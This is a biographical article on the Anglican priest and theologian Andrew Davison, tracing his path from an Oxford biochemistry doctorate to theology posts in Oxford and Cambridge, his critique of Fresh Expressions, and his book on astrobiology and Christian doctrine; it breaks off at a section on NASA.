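# Andrew Davison: from Oxford biochemistry to Cambridge's Starbridge professorship

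## Chemistry, biochemistry and the path to ordination, 1992–2006

Andrew Davison, born in 1974, is an Anglican priest and theologian who began as a scientist. Since September 2024 he has been Regius Professor of Divinity at the University of Oxford, a chair Henry VIII founded in 1535 (Merton College, Oxford, *Revd Professor Andrew Davison to give inaugural lecture as Regius Professor*, 2026). He is also a residentiary canon of Christ Church Cathedral, one of the senior priests on its permanent staff. He came to Oxford from Cambridge, where he held a post in theology and natural sciences for ten years.

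Davison has undergraduate degrees and doctorates in both science and theology. Short biographies often list the undergraduate degrees as MAs, which can mislead, since Oxford and Cambridge turn a BA into an MA after a few years without further study. The University of Cambridge dates his chemistry BA to 1996 and MA to 1999, and his theology BA to 2002 and MA to 2009.

Anyone looking him up will also find Andrew J. Davison, who works on robot vision at Imperial College London, and Andrew P. Davison, who works in neuroinformatics, the computing side of brain research. The theologian's middle name is Paul, so he has the same initials as the neuroinformatics researcher. The library catalogue entry in Index Theologicus, *Davison, Andrew 1974-*, distinguishes him by listing his full name with his biochemistry doctorate and later theological posts.

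### From chemistry to a doctorate on cell membranes

Davison went to Merton College, Oxford, in 1992 to read chemistry. In *Why is there something rather than nothing?* (2016), an interview for the Salvation Army magazine The War Cry, he told the journalist Nigel Bovey that as a child he bought the chemistry sets his school friends no longer wanted. He admitted to Todd Ream, who hosts a podcast for the journal Christian Scholar's Review, that the colours and explosions were a large part of the appeal. He also wanted to know what the world is made of, and he was good at chemistry, which matters in England because pupils have to specialise before university.

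Davison's first degree, in Chemistry with Biochemistry and Biophysics, took four years. Biochemistry applies chemistry to living cells, so the doctorate that followed was a small change of subject. He was at Merton until 1999, according to Christ Church, Oxford, and took the DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, in 2000. Such a gap is common, because the thesis examination and formal award often come after a student has moved away.

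The Medical Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the work. In *Believing*, an article for the Church Times newspaper, Davison (2016) remembered these as cheerful years, partly because scientists work in groups. He thought the British Heart Foundation's researchers gave the best parties, and he campaigned successfully for a desk in their laboratory.

Davison told Bovey that his research examined how cells build up and break down the molecules of their fatty membranes, with special attention to liver lymphoma. The thesis title, its supervisor and any resulting papers remain untraced.

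A membrane surrounds every cell and consists largely of phospholipids, fatty molecules with a phosphorus-containing group at one end. Before a cell divides, it has to make more phospholipids for new membrane from smaller building blocks such as phosphoethanolamine. Lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, can spread to the liver. Because cancer cells tend to divide quickly, an unusual amount of these building blocks in the liver may be a sign that lymphoma has spread there.

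Other Oxford researchers had tested that idea shortly before Davison's doctorate. In *Abnormal phosphomonoester signals in 31P MR spectra from patients with hepatic lymphoma*, Dixon, Angus and colleagues (1991) examined the livers of 22 patients by phosphorus magnetic resonance spectroscopy. The patient lies in a strong magnet, and phosphorus atoms give off radio signals at slightly different frequencies depending on the molecule they are in. The researchers compared the signal from phosphomonoesters, the chemical family that includes phosphoethanolamine, with the signal from ATP, which carries energy around the cell. The ratio was high in every patient whose scans already showed lymphoma in the liver. It was also high in five of nine patients who had normal scans but abnormal liver blood tests, and in three of the eight whose scans and blood tests were both normal. Those last three results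 could be early detections or false alarms, and the study was too small to show which.

Thomas, Dixon and colleagues (1994) obtained firmer evidence from mice in *Phosphorus metabolism during growth of lymphoma in mouse liver*, because they could examine the liver tissue under a microscope and measure how far the cancer had spread. The more lymphoma there was, the higher the phosphomonoester signal was relative to that of the phosphodiesters, a second family of phosphorus compounds. Liver extracts showed that phosphoethanolamine accounted for most of the phosphomonoester peak. Davison did not co-write either paper, and no public source connects him with the group or its method. The two studies only show the sort of question his one-sentence description refers to.

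### Why he turned to theology

In *New Regius Professors appointed in the Faculty of Theology and Religion*, the University of Oxford's announcement of his chair there, Davison said that Oxford was where his love of theology "first blossomed, as an undergraduate in chemistry". In interviews he gives more detail and describes a much less comfortable experience than this suggests.

Davison grew up in an ordinary Church of England parish. In his teens he joined a house church, a small congregation independent of the established denominations, whose members read the Bible as literal history. In *Dialling down the drama in the science and religion debate*, he wrote that he arrived at university believing that God had made the world in six days, six thousand years ago. When he saw how strong the evidence against this was, he nearly lost his faith. He told Ream that the main problem was authority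 rather than the science, because people he had trusted had relied on discredited science and he no longer knew which of their other claims to believe.

Friends then introduced him to medieval Christian thinkers, above all Thomas Aquinas, the 13th-century theologian and philosopher. Their appetite for questions struck him, and he became sure that any of the leading medieval writers could have accepted evolution without difficulty. None of them ever encountered the theory, so this was a judgement about their temperament and method, but it was enough to relieve the pressure he felt. He had also started going to his college chapel, where the services followed set texts and the church calendar. He told Ream that this kind of worship didn't depend on how he felt.

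He kept thinking about the questions after the crisis had passed. He noticed that he often lay awake over theology, now with pleasure, but never over biochemistry. He has told this story to Bovey, to Ream, and to Joy Marie Clarkson in Clarkson (2025), *Why Are People Returning to Church?*, a podcast interview for Plough magazine. He recommends the same test to people who ask him for career advice.

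By his account, those sleepless nights and his volunteering at an Oxford hospice led him towards ordination. He volunteered once or twice a week during his doctorate, at the suggestion of the chaplain of another Oxford college, Lincoln. Sometimes he had remarkable conversations there, and sometimes all he could do was sit with a dying person. He told Clarkson that it was the most rewarding part of his week and that it turned him towards pastoral work, the part of a priest's job that involves caring for people.

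He then tried out the job. For about a year of his DPhil, he occasionally spent a week in a parish, shadowing the clergy. He also watched Merton's chaplain closely and read *The Country Parson*, a handbook for clergy by the 17th-century priest and poet George Herbert. His decision felt calm, and he trusted it more for that because he is wary of choices made in fervour. He expected it to end his academic life altogether, not just his work in science.

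All of this is Davison's own testimony, and the earliest of these interviews dates from about sixteen years after the doctorate. He warned Ream that he had told the story so often that he might be remembering the telling and not the events. He put the crisis of faith near the centre with Ream and Bovey, but named only the hospice and the sleepless nights when Clarkson asked how he had come to study both subjects. The accounts don't contradict each other on the order of events. His interest in theology began during the chemistry degree, and the wish to be ordained followed during the doctorate, so the 2024 remark about his undergraduate days is accurate but incomplete.

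### A second degree and a theological college

After leaving Merton, Davison split a year between Florence and New York. He then moved to Cambridge and began a new undergraduate degree, in theology, which he finished in 2002. A theology degree trains students to read the Bible and later Christian texts critically, trace how beliefs developed, and argue about them.

The Church of England paid for the degree as part of Davison's preparation, since he had already gone through its process for choosing future clergy. He told Ream that the Church does not want its trainees to run up debts, and that a candidate with serious debts must discuss them with the bishop before ordination. The Church also sometimes marks a trainee as a potential theological educator, which may allow a more expensive course but, in his experience, does not lead to a job afterwards.

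Davison read for the degree at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, according to the college's *The Revd Professor Andrew Davison*. He trained for ministry at Westcott House, a theological college in Cambridge. Theological colleges prepare people for ordination and teach the practical side of the work, such as leading services, preaching, and visiting the sick and the bereaved.

Cambridge also offered undergraduates papers on theology and science. Davison, despite his doctorate in biochemistry, chose not to take them because, as he told Ream, he couldn't think theologically about science until he had learned to think theologically. He also believed he had left science behind.

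Davison thinks the laboratory prepared him well for theology. People often ask which part of his scientific training helps him most, and he has answered that it was a willingness to think about things that nobody can fully understand. Biochemists study objects too small to see or too complicated to observe whole, so they work with models, simplified pictures that get something right and leave a lot out. Davison is a realist about these models, which means he holds that a good one captures something true about a thing that exists whether or not anyone is modelling it. He takes the same view of statements about God, which he thinks can be true without being complete.

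He also argues that scientists rely on trust in the published and scrutinised work of others, because none of them could personally check more than a small fraction of what their field takes as known. He considers Christian belief a similar kind of communal knowledge, tested by a very large number of people over many centuries.

The comparison is stronger for models than for testing. A second laboratory can repeat an experiment and fail to get the result. Davison's examples for faith were that having a baby may shake a person's disbelief in God, and a terrible event may shake a person's belief. Such experiences do change minds, but two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same one, with no agreed way to settle who is right. He makes a decent case that science and theology call for some of the same habits of mind, but a much weaker one that they check their claims equally well.

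### Deacon, priest and curate

Sources differ on when Davison was ordained. The University of Cambridge and Index Theologicus give 2003. The British government's *Appointment of Canon and Regius Professor of Divinity* (2024) and Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, give 2004.

Both dates can be right, because the Church of England ordains its priests twice. A bishop ordains them first as deacons and then, usually about a year later, as priests. A deacon can preach, baptise, take funerals and help at communion, the service in which Christians share bread and wine in memory of Jesus's last meal. Only a priest can preside at communion, or pronounce God's forgiveness and blessing over a congregation. The government's date is for the priesthood, while Cambridge says only "ordained", so Davison probably became a deacon in 2003 and a priest in 2004. Index Theologicus gives the earlier year for his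 ordination as an Anglican *Pfarrer*, but that is a general German word for a minister and needn't mean he was ordained as a priest that year.

A curacy is the first post after theological college, held in a parish under an experienced priest. A person can hold it as a deacon and then as a priest. Christ Church, Oxford, explains it as being "a trainee clergyman". In 2024 the government used the phrase found in Church documents, writing that Davison "served his title" at St Dunstan, Bellingham. The "title" is the post itself, and the Church ordinarily ordains people only when they have one to go to.

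Davison spent three years in Bellingham, in south-east London, in the Church of England's Diocese of Southwark. He described the parish to Ream as a council estate (housing built by a local authority for rent) and as quite deprived in many ways. He speaks only well of his time there, but has published little about his week-to-week work.

He had planned to stay in work of this kind, but in 2006 he went back to Oxford to teach Christian doctrine at St Stephen's House, a theological college like the one where he had trained. He has joked more than once that he never reached escape velocity from the university. He also told Clarkson that when he gave up the laboratory he had failed to see that he could have found pastoral work without leaving, because universities are full of people who need looking after.

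## Teaching future priests in Oxford and Cambridge, 2006–2014

Davison worked at St Stephen's House as its tutor in Christian doctrine, the study of what Christians believe and how those beliefs fit together. A doctrine tutor teaches ordinands (people training for ordination) about subjects such as the Trinity, salvation and the sacraments, usually by lecturing, leading seminars and marking essays. The subject has practical uses. For example, parents who want their baby baptised may ask a priest what baptism does, and the answer should be consistent with what the priest says at a funeral the next day. Tutors also tend to join in the college's daily worship, look after a group of students and help report on their progress to the bishops.

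According to *Appointment of Canon and Regius Professor of Divinity*, Davison also became junior chaplain of Merton in 2006. A junior chaplain helps run chapel services and care for students, so the job took him back to the chapel he had known as a student.

In 2010 he moved to Westcott House, where he had trained, and continued to teach doctrine. Index Theologicus also lists him as assistant director of studies, which suggests he helped organise the courses.

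Both colleges belong to the catholic side of the Church of England, which puts communion at the centre of worship and stresses continuity with the Church before the Reformation. St Stephen's House is the more traditional, and many of its students have opposed the ordination of women as priests. Westcott House is usually described as liberal catholic. Its worship is similar, but it has been readier to accept women priests and modern criticism of the Bible, and it shares teaching with colleges of other denominations in Cambridge. Davison taught much the same subject at both colleges, though their students might have disagreed about whether women could be priests.

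### A part-time doctorate on finitude

Davison began teaching doctrine without a doctorate in it. According to Christ Church, Oxford, he studied for one part-time during his Oxford years and his first few years back in Cambridge, which awarded him the PhD in 2013. The Cambridge theologian Catherine Pickstock supervised him. He wrote on how Aquinas and John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan about forty years younger, understood finitude, the condition of being limited. His biographies don't describe his argument, so what follows is the standard contrast between the two thinkers, which may not match his conclusions.

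An oak tree is limited in that it stands in one place, will die, and can't see or think. Aquinas and Scotus agreed that God made the oak and that God has no limits, but they disagreed about what makes the oak limited.

Aquinas distinguished what an oak is from the fact that it exists. A botanist could describe an oak completely without settling whether there are any, so its existence must come from something else, and ultimately from God. Aquinas thought that existence has no limit of its own but becomes limited when a particular kind of thing receives it, a little as a jug limits the water it receives. Unlike the jug, though, the oak is nothing at all before it exists. God doesn't receive existence from anywhere, so nothing limits it. On this account, calling the oak finite means that it has only the share of existence that an oak can receive.

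Scotus did not accept that existence is really distinct from the thing that has it, so he couldn't explain the limit in this way. He compared being with a colour. A pale white and an intense white are both white, and the intensity is not a second ingredient mixed into the whiteness. He thought being likewise has a finite and an infinite degree. The oak is finite because of the degree of being it has, which is a fact about the oak itself rather than its origin.

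This affects how people can talk about God. Scotus held that "being" must have one core meaning for God and for the oak, because otherwise the key word in an argument from creatures to God would change meaning halfway through. Aquinas preferred analogy, using one word in related but different senses, because God simply is, while the oak has being from God.

Pickstock had a stake in this dispute because she led Radical Orthodoxy with John Milbank and Graham Ward. This theological movement of the 1990s traces much of what it dislikes in modern thought to mistakes made in the late Middle Ages. It blames Scotus more than most, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* points out. The movement objects that a single concept of being puts God and the oak on the same scale, with God merely at the top. Scotus's defenders reply that he was making a claim about concepts, and that two things can fall under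 one concept without having any ingredient in common. That seems a good reply, but Aquinas's account does tie a creature's limits more closely to its dependence on God, which may be part of its appeal to a theologian interested in creation.

Davison had been reading Aquinas since friends introduced him to medieval theology during his chemistry degree. He now calls himself a Thomist, someone who takes Aquinas as a starting point, but says he doesn't think Aquinas had all the answers. In the acknowledgements to *Participation in God* (2019), he names Pickstock and Janet Martin Soskice as the teachers he owes most to on its subject. He also describes the Aquinas reading group he set up with the theologian John Hughes in Cambridge's divinity faculty in about 2013.

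Davison can be critical of other Thomists, particularly on biology. Reviewing a book on Aquinas's view of creation for the Church Times, he objected to the suggestion that biologists needn't be troubled by the idea that higher human functions have no natural basis. He thought this would seem weak to "all but the most fervent Thomist". A Church Times reviewer of *Participation in God* made a similar complaint about Davison, finding him "too reserved in admitting the saint's limitations".

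### "For the Parish" and its critics

The Church of England divides all of England into parishes, and everyone who lives in one has a claim on its church, even if they never attend. In 2004 the report *Mission-shaped Church* argued that parishes could no longer reach everyone on their own, and recommended adding new kinds of congregation for people whose lives don't centre on where they live. The programme that followed, shared with the Methodists and others, was called Fresh Expressions. According to The Living Church, an American Anglican magazine, Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, called the combination of old and new a "mixed economy" in his foreword to the report.

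Davison's part in the argument began at a conference at St Stephen's House in January 2009. He and Alison Milbank, a priest who taught literature and religion at the University of Nottingham, each gave a paper, and people there asked them to combine the papers in a pamphlet. It grew into a book. *For the Parish* (Davison and Milbank, 2010) argues that Fresh Expressions rests on bad theology and gives in to the consumer culture that the Church ought to resist.

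Their main objection is that the programme separates form from content, treating Christianity as a message that the Church can repackage for different audiences with little loss. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they reply that a community's beliefs are part of its shared practices rather than something separate underneath them. For instance, a person learns what communion means largely by taking it with other people, so a group that drops the practice may lose some of the belief.

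The book connects this with mediation, the idea that God reaches people through physical and human things such as bread, words and other believers. If that is right, belonging to the Church is part of being saved, not just a useful means to salvation that planners may redesign at will.

Davison and Milbank also object to sorting worshippers by taste. A parish church is for whoever lives nearby, but a congregation of bikers or book-group members starts with people who are already alike. They trace the practice to the Homogeneous Unit Principle, an American idea that people come to faith more easily if they don't have to cross a cultural boundary. Even if that works, they think it abandons the Church's job of reconciling people who are different. The introduction pokes fun at the name Fresh Expressions, mentioning that an American brand of scented cat litter already used it.

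Bishop Graham Cray had chaired the report's working group and now led the Fresh Expressions team. In a long rebuttal, *For the Parish by Andrew Davison and Alison Milbank* (Cray, 2010), he called the book discourteous and said that it attacked a caricature.

His most damaging objection was factual. He wrote that Davison had told him he worked from a literature search and had not visited a single fresh expression. The book claimed that the average fresh expression had little or nothing to do with its parish. Cray answered that parish churches had founded most of them, including twelve of the examples in *Mission-shaped Church*. The book's introduction supports him, citing a 2007 report to the General Synod, the Church's parliament, that over half of parishes had started a fresh expression or were about to. It is hard to see how congregations so widespread in parishes could have so little to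 do with them.

Even so, part of the theological complaint still holds. Davison and Milbank say they accept a parish using football or a reading group to meet people who don't go to church, but they object to treating the group as a church in its own right. That objection applies whoever founded the group.

On form and content, Cray replied that the report had only warned against confusing Christianity with the habits of one time and place, such as the belief that the Church could teach the scriptures only from the Authorised Version, the English Bible of 1611. He also noted that *For the Parish* warmly describes how the Church once took over pagan May celebrations, and asked why Christians couldn't do the same with today's culture. This is a strong point, because it shows that Davison and Milbank accept some changes of form. So their disagreement with Cray is about which changes do harm,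 and a general argument about form and content can't settle that.

Cray found the charge of segregation more convincing at first sight than most of the others. He argued that a congregation for one kind of person is meant as a starting point, and that many ordinary parish congregations also consist of one kind of person. He gave no figures for how often the new groups become more mixed. The blogger emergentkiwi (2011), in *emerging responses to For the Parish, chapter 4*, found much to applaud in this chapter too, including its call for reconciliation within local churches.

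Cray attributed the first six chapters of the book to Davison. The University of Nottingham's *Restoring 'Fresh Expressions' to the Parish as the Focus of Mission* credits Davison with drafting the first five, which contain most of the attack, and Milbank with substantially editing those and drafting the rest. The university's account is more detailed, but it comes from a submission meant to show the influence of Milbank's research.

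No direct reply to Cray from Davison or Milbank has been found. The argument continued in public debates in Liverpool in 2012 and Edinburgh in 2013. The book sold 3,137 copies in its first three years. Stephen Cottrell, later Archbishop of York, called it the most serious and important book on Anglican mission he had read for many years. Martyn Percy, who ran a theological college near Oxford, said that nearly all the ordinands there had read and discussed at least part of it.

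The churches kept the programme but took the criticism seriously. *Fresh Expressions in the Mission of the Church*, the 2012 report of a joint Anglican and Methodist working party, devoted a chapter to theological objections. In a passage that the University of Nottingham quotes, the working party wrote that Davison and Milbank's criticisms "cannot be dismissed" and called for practical safeguards, including a commitment to the sacraments and cooperation with the local parish. The Methodist Conference nevertheless affirmed the mixed economy as an "enduring model".

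Foulger (2017) discusses Davison and Milbank's critique of the Fresh Expressions movement in *Present in Every Place*, a Durham doctoral thesis. He concludes that the Church should stop pursuing geographical coverage as an end in itself and instead find ways to be present to places as they are. Gough (2022), in *How successful is Davison and Milbank's critique of the Fresh Expressions movement*, asks whether their book discredited the movement or misunderstood it. Milbank returned to the subject in *The Once and Future Parish*, which Avis (2023) endorsed in *Book review*.

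### Two books on faith and reason

Davison next edited *Imaginative Apologetics* (2011), a collection of ten essays on apologetics, the practice of making a reasoned case for Christian belief. John Milbank wrote the foreword. In the extract that Mars Hill Audio reproduces, he complains that apologetics has come to mean defending the faith on an opponent's terms. For example, a Christian who looks for laboratory evidence because a sceptic says nothing else counts has already conceded the main point.

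Davison wanted an apologetics that "embraces the whole of human reason", a phrase Ordway quotes in *Imaginative Apologetics*, her review of the collection. For him, reason includes the imagination. Alison Milbank's essay, for example, discusses "making strange", or presenting something familiar so that readers see it afresh.

The collection only partly delivers this. Bailey, in *imaginative apologetics book review*, thought it opened important conversations, but that its chapters were often too brief to make a significant argument and only a couple focused on imagination. The contents support this. The first two essays deal with faith and reason, and the last, by Alister McGrath, deals with science and religion. These are among the most familiar subjects in apologetics.

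*The Love of Wisdom*, an introduction to Western philosophy for theology students, is closer to a tutor's daily work. Its seventeen chapters run from the thinkers before Plato to the present. The New Testament warns Christians not to let philosophy take them captive, and Davison (2013) argues that the best protection is to study more of it. Everyone already has assumptions about time, knowledge and causes, he says, and the unexamined ones have the most influence. He mentions two theological books whose decisive step depends, without acknowledgement, on Hegel, the 19th-century philosopher who thought that reality develops through conflicts and their resolution. Davison suspects that if the authors had named Hegel, they might have asked whether he was right.

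Davison makes Aquinas the "fulcrum" of the book and takes from him two reasons for theologians to study philosophy. The first is that it helps them state their beliefs clearly. The second is that it helps them talk to people who don't accept the Bible, by starting from things those people will concede. This second reason is in slight tension with Milbank's warning about an opponent's territory. Davison could hold both views, since a person can start from what someone else believes without accepting their limits on what counts as a reason, but the two books differ in emphasis.

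The book is a better introduction to medieval thought than to modern thought. One footnote swaps the definitions of analytic truths, which depend only on the meanings of words, and synthetic truths, which depend on what the world is like. This distinction is basic in Kant. Davison also suggests, without giving evidence, that Voltaire's response to the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 can mark the beginning of modern atheism. He says little about why a philosopher should start from the Bible and not from another religion's scriptures, although he is open about writing for Christians.

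Davison also wrote for clergy and churchgoers. His books for them include *Why Sacraments?* (2013) and *Care for the Dying* (2014), a practical guide written with the physician Sioned Evans. He had first encountered the subject of the guide as a hospice volunteer.

By the end of 2013 Davison had doctorates in both biochemistry and theology. He also had a method drawn from scholasticism, the philosophy of the medieval universities. It involves asking what kind of cause is at work, or in what sense a word applies, before arguing whether a claim is true. He had not yet written a book about science. In 2014 Cambridge gave him a post in theology and natural sciences, his first job that drew on both doctorates.

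## The Starbridge post at Cambridge, 2014–2024

The novelist Susan Howatch had funded the post Davison took up in 2014, which was then twenty years old. She made her first fortune from blockbusters such as *Penmarric*. In the 1980s she became a Christian and began a series of six novels about the 20th-century Church of England, set in an invented cathedral town called Starbridge, which drew on Salisbury. In *Susan Howatch's Second Journey* (Christianity Today, 1998), she described living in Salisbury for about three years, a hundred yards from the front of the cathedral, and being "hypnotized" by it.

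Wroe (1993), in *Writer donates pounds 1m to strike blow for theology*, described the origins of the gift in The Independent. Howatch had been reading John Polkinghorne, a Cambridge physicist and priest, and concluded that science and faith don't contradict each other. When she read that someone had endowed a theology chair at the University of Kent for £300,000, she considered doing something similar. At a dinner she happened to sit next to Polkinghorne, who had proposed such a post to Cambridge the week before. A chair there cost far more than £300,000, so her £1 million went to a permanent lectureship in theology and natural science, named after her fictional town of Starbridge.

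Fraser Watts, a priest and psychologist, became the first Starbridge Lecturer in 1994, according to Gresham College's *The Revd Dr Fraser Watts*. He later became a reader, which was then the Cambridge rank just below professor.

### The argument in The Independent

The Independent supported the gift in its leading article of 18 March 1993, *Two cultures converge*. It suggested that science could explain how the world came into existence while religious thinkers asked why. It also praised theologians for not using God to fill gaps in physics that later research might close.

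Richard Dawkins, the Oxford zoologist and critic of religion, replied the same day in a letter printed under the heading *Scientific versus theological knowledge*. He listed scientific findings about human origins, from the age of the universe to natural selection, and said theology had been wrong on every one of these questions. If all the achievements of theologians disappeared tomorrow, he asked, "would anyone notice the smallest difference?" He ended by asking, "What makes you think that 'theology' is a subject at all?"

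Another reader, Denis Alexander, who edited the journal Science & Christian Belief, welcomed the lectureship but was surprised that Howatch had only just discovered that science wasn't destroying religion. In *1m pounds for theology is beyond belief*, Larry Adler (1993), presumably the harmonica player of that name who lived in London, blamed theology for the fatwa on Salman Rushdie and sarcastically imagined starving children in Somalia cheering the lectureship. Paul Caira retorted that nobody would have objected if Howatch had spent the money on herself.

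The Cambridge divinity professors Ford, Hooker and Lash answered Adler in *Exploring an issue of concern to millions* (1993). They conceded that theology has a mixed record but pointed out that the natural sciences do too, citing military research. They wrote that theology tries to understand religion and the questions it raises, and that public discussion of those questions ought to be good because millions of people care about them.

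That is a sound reason for a university to teach the subject, but it answers only half of Dawkins's letter, because he also doubted that theologians had ever discovered anything. A faculty could study religion well without showing that any statement about God is true. Davison holds that such statements can be true, so he needs a stronger defence than the one his future colleagues gave.

In April the Vice-Chancellor, David Williams, wrote to correct the impression that the money had come before the academic case. He said that Cambridge had accepted the case some time earlier and was already looking for funds when Howatch came forward (Williams, 1993, *Funds for theology*). The wider quarrel continued into December, when Keith Ward complained in *The teaching of theology is not dependent on a set of religious beliefs* (1993) that Dawkins had twice said in the newspaper that universities shouldn't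 teach theology.

### From lecturer to professor

On 14 November 2013, the Faculty of Divinity, University of Cambridge (2013), announced Davison's appointment to the Starbridge Lectureship and said he would join in April 2014. He later became a senior lecturer and then an associate professor. The second change was probably only a change of title, because the university renamed its senior lecturers associate professors in October 2021. He received the title of professor in 2023.

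Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, gives the post's full title as "Starbridge Professor of Theology and Natural Sciences (Grade 11)". Under the 2021 changes to academic titles, "Professor (Grade 11)" replaced "Reader", partly because people abroad didn't understand the old title. The University of Cambridge kept plain "Professor" for Grade 12, the level above, and specified that endowments for professorships fund posts at Grade 12.

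Howatch endowed a lectureship, and the University of Cambridge lists her gift in its ordinances as the Starbridge Lectureship Fund. "Chair" normally means an established professorship, so it isn't the right word for Davison's post. He was a professor, but the rank was his own and didn't pass automatically to his successor. After he left, the faculty advertised the job as *Starbridge Assistant Professor in Theology and Natural Science* (2024), at a salary of £45,585 to £57,696.

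According to the advertisement, the holder designs and teaches a full undergraduate course on theology and natural science and a shorter one for master's students, supervises research, and helps teach Christian doctrine more generally.

In May 2025 Cambridge's Faculty of Divinity named Joanna Leidenhag of the University of Leeds as Davison's successor. She was due to start in October 2026, after finishing a research project at Leeds, so she should now hold the post, but her arrival is unconfirmed. The faculty called the post the "Starbridge professorship" but didn't give her grade.

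Davison also became a fellow of Corpus Christi in 2014 and its Dean of Chapel in 2019. As dean he oversaw the chapel, the college's links with parishes where it is patron, and two sermon series dating from the 16th century. From 2015 to 2021 he was Canon Philosopher at St Albans Cathedral, which the University of Cambridge describes as the first position of its kind in the Church of England. He spent nine years on the official dialogue between Anglicans and Roman Catholics in England and Wales, and served on a Church of England commission on marriage and sexuality.

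### Sharing in God

*Participation in God* (2019), Davison's first large book in the post, is mainly about doctrine and metaphysics, the study of what there is at the most general level. Participation means sharing in something or receiving a share from it. Aquinas liked to explain it with fire. Iron in a forge glows because it has received heat, whereas fire is hot by nature. Likewise, an oak receives existence and a kind person receives goodness from God, who is existence and goodness by nature. Davison finds the idea in the Bible and Plato, and uses it to connect Christian beliefs that people often study separately.

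Aristotle complained that participation, as Plato used it, was only a metaphor. Davison gives the idea more content by going through Aristotle's own kinds of cause. On his account, God is the source that makes a creature exist, the original it resembles and the goal it tends towards, but not the material it consists of. This last point keeps the theory from implying that creatures are pieces of God.

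The weakest part is resemblance. An oak has a size, a shape and a lifespan, and God has none of these, so it isn't obvious what they could have in common. A Thomist answers that words such as "good" apply to both by analogy. Readers who doubt this will probably still think participation is a metaphor, even after the detail about causes.

### Cooperation and building in nature

Davison's papers on biology deal with mutualism and niche construction, two processes that popular accounts of evolution tend to neglect. In mutualism, members of different species benefit each other. For example, many trees supply sugars to fungi on their roots and get minerals in return. In niche construction, organisms change their surroundings and so change which traits will help them survive. Beavers build dams that create ponds, and the ponds then favour beavers suited to living in them.

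In 2020 Davison edited two journal issues, one on mutualism and one on the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis, a proposal to give more weight to how organisms shape their own evolution. Niche construction is a main theme of the proposal, though many biologists reply that standard theory already has room for it. Davison contributed a paper to the second issue called *All Creatures That on Earth Do Make a Dwelling*. Its subtitle includes the phrase "the ubiquity of creaturely making", so he evidently wants to extend the idea of making well beyond human beings. In a 2022 paper, he looks for the roots of gratitude in non-human cooperation.

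His public profiles list these papers without describing their arguments, but it is easy to see why their subject would appeal to a Thomist. Aquinas thought that God shares with creatures the dignity of being real causes, and a beaver that helps make the conditions for later beavers is a good example.

Mutualism is harder for a theologian to use. Each partner gains, so natural selection can explain the cooperation without any generosity, and some partners cheat. Parasitism is also very common, so a theologian who sees God's goodness reflected in the partnership between a tree and its fungus has to address parasites such as the tapeworm too.

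### Life on other worlds

Davison spent the academic year 2016–17 at the Center of Theological Inquiry, an independent institute in Princeton, New Jersey. He was there on a programme about the social implications of astrobiology, the study of how life begins and where else it might exist. In a report from Princeton for Cambridge's Faculty of Divinity, he said that popular magazines had discussed aliens and Christianity for at least 150 years, and that the subject even comes up in Trollope's novel *Barchester Towers*, but that the discussion had hardly developed.

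Davison later traced Christian discussion of life beyond Earth back to the 15th century. In *From the Author; Astrobiology and the Christian Doctrine*, a piece for his publisher, he named eight writers who had mentioned it, from Nicholas of Cusa to Paul Tillich. Only the Protestant reformer Philip Melanchthon found the idea disturbing. The others were untroubled, which seems to be why they rarely wrote more than a page or two about it.

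*Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine* (2023) is the longer treatment Davison thought was missing. Thomistica's detailed review, also titled *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine*, covers his discussion of creation, revelation, the image of God, salvation and the end of the world. Davison argues that alien intelligence wouldn't make humans less valuable, because being like God isn't a competition. He also rejects the common story that Copernicus demoted the Earth by moving it from the centre of the universe, since the centre was the lowest place in the older picture and putting the Earth among the planets was more of a promotion.

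Davison's longest discussion, at five chapters, is of the Incarnation, the belief that God became human in Jesus. In *Multiple Incarnations*, Davison (2023) writes that theologians largely rejected the idea of more than one incarnation until the 20th century.

Reasoning creatures on a distant planet might have gone wrong morally, as Christians believe humans have. God might then save them through Jesus, become one of them, as he became human, or help them in some other way. Davison asks in turn whether a second incarnation would be possible, necessary, and suitable.

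Davison's case that more than one incarnation is possible depends on a distinction between a person (who someone is) and a nature (what they are). Christians traditionally believe that God is three persons, and that one of them, the Son, took on a human nature in Jesus while keeping his divine one. Since the Son is unlimited, taking on one created nature doesn't use up his capacity to take on another. Aquinas had already argued that multiple incarnations were possible.

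The theologian Brian Hebblethwaite argued the opposite in a paper that Davison discusses. He worried, roughly, that Jesus and the alien would have to be the same person, and that one person can't live two separate creaturely lives without a kind of split personality. But the traditional doctrine already gives the Son a divine mind that knows everything and a human mind that had to learn to talk. Anyone who accepts that has little reason to reject a third mind, though adding one makes the doctrine worse for those who already find it incoherent.

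Davison denies that another incarnation is necessary. He follows Aquinas, who wrote that the grace of Christ would be enough "even for many worlds, if they existed".

Davison bases his positive case on the remaining idea, suitability. Aquinas illustrated it with a traveller who could complete a journey on foot but would do better on a horse. Davison expects God's dealings with any creatures to express God's character, suit the creatures concerned, and be more generous than the minimum. He thinks it would be fitting for every intelligent species to be able to turn to a person rather than a foreign idea. He is therefore open to the idea of many incarnations but does not claim that they have happened.

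This is a careful way to handle a question with no evidence, but suitability is a loose standard. Davison's own history includes two thinkers who reasoned from what would suit a good creator and reached opposite conclusions. Albert the Great, who taught Aquinas, argued that other worlds would be unfitting because their inhabitants could never deal with one another. The astronomer Johannes Kepler thought it would be odd for God to use up all his skill on the Earth.

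Davison argues that the Bible mentions only one incarnation because it is about human salvation and so had no need to mention others. Robert Verrill (2024), in a review titled *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine*, pointed out that this argument works only while humans and aliens are apart. If they met, what God had done for the aliens might come to matter to humans.

Thomistica's reviewer recommended the book but thought that Davison gave up too much of Aquinas's theory of the mind. Aquinas held that no natural process can produce the power to reason, because reasoning doesn't depend on a bodily organ as sight does. Davison wrote that he was "reluctant to go down that road unnecessarily". The reviewer considered the immaterial soul central to Aquinas's theology and saw no need for this reluctance, though it fits with Davison's earlier criticism of other Thomists on biology.

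Keith Ward, who had argued with Dawkins in 1993, reviewed the book for the Church Times thirty years later and called it "surely a modern classic in the field". According to Ward, Davison thinks the only common belief that needs much revision is that we live in the last days of creation.

### What NASA paid for

On 22 December 2021 The Times published an interview with Davison under a headline saying that NASA "enlists priest to prepare for an alien discovery". Within days the New York Post and many social media users were saying that NASA had hired 24 theologians.

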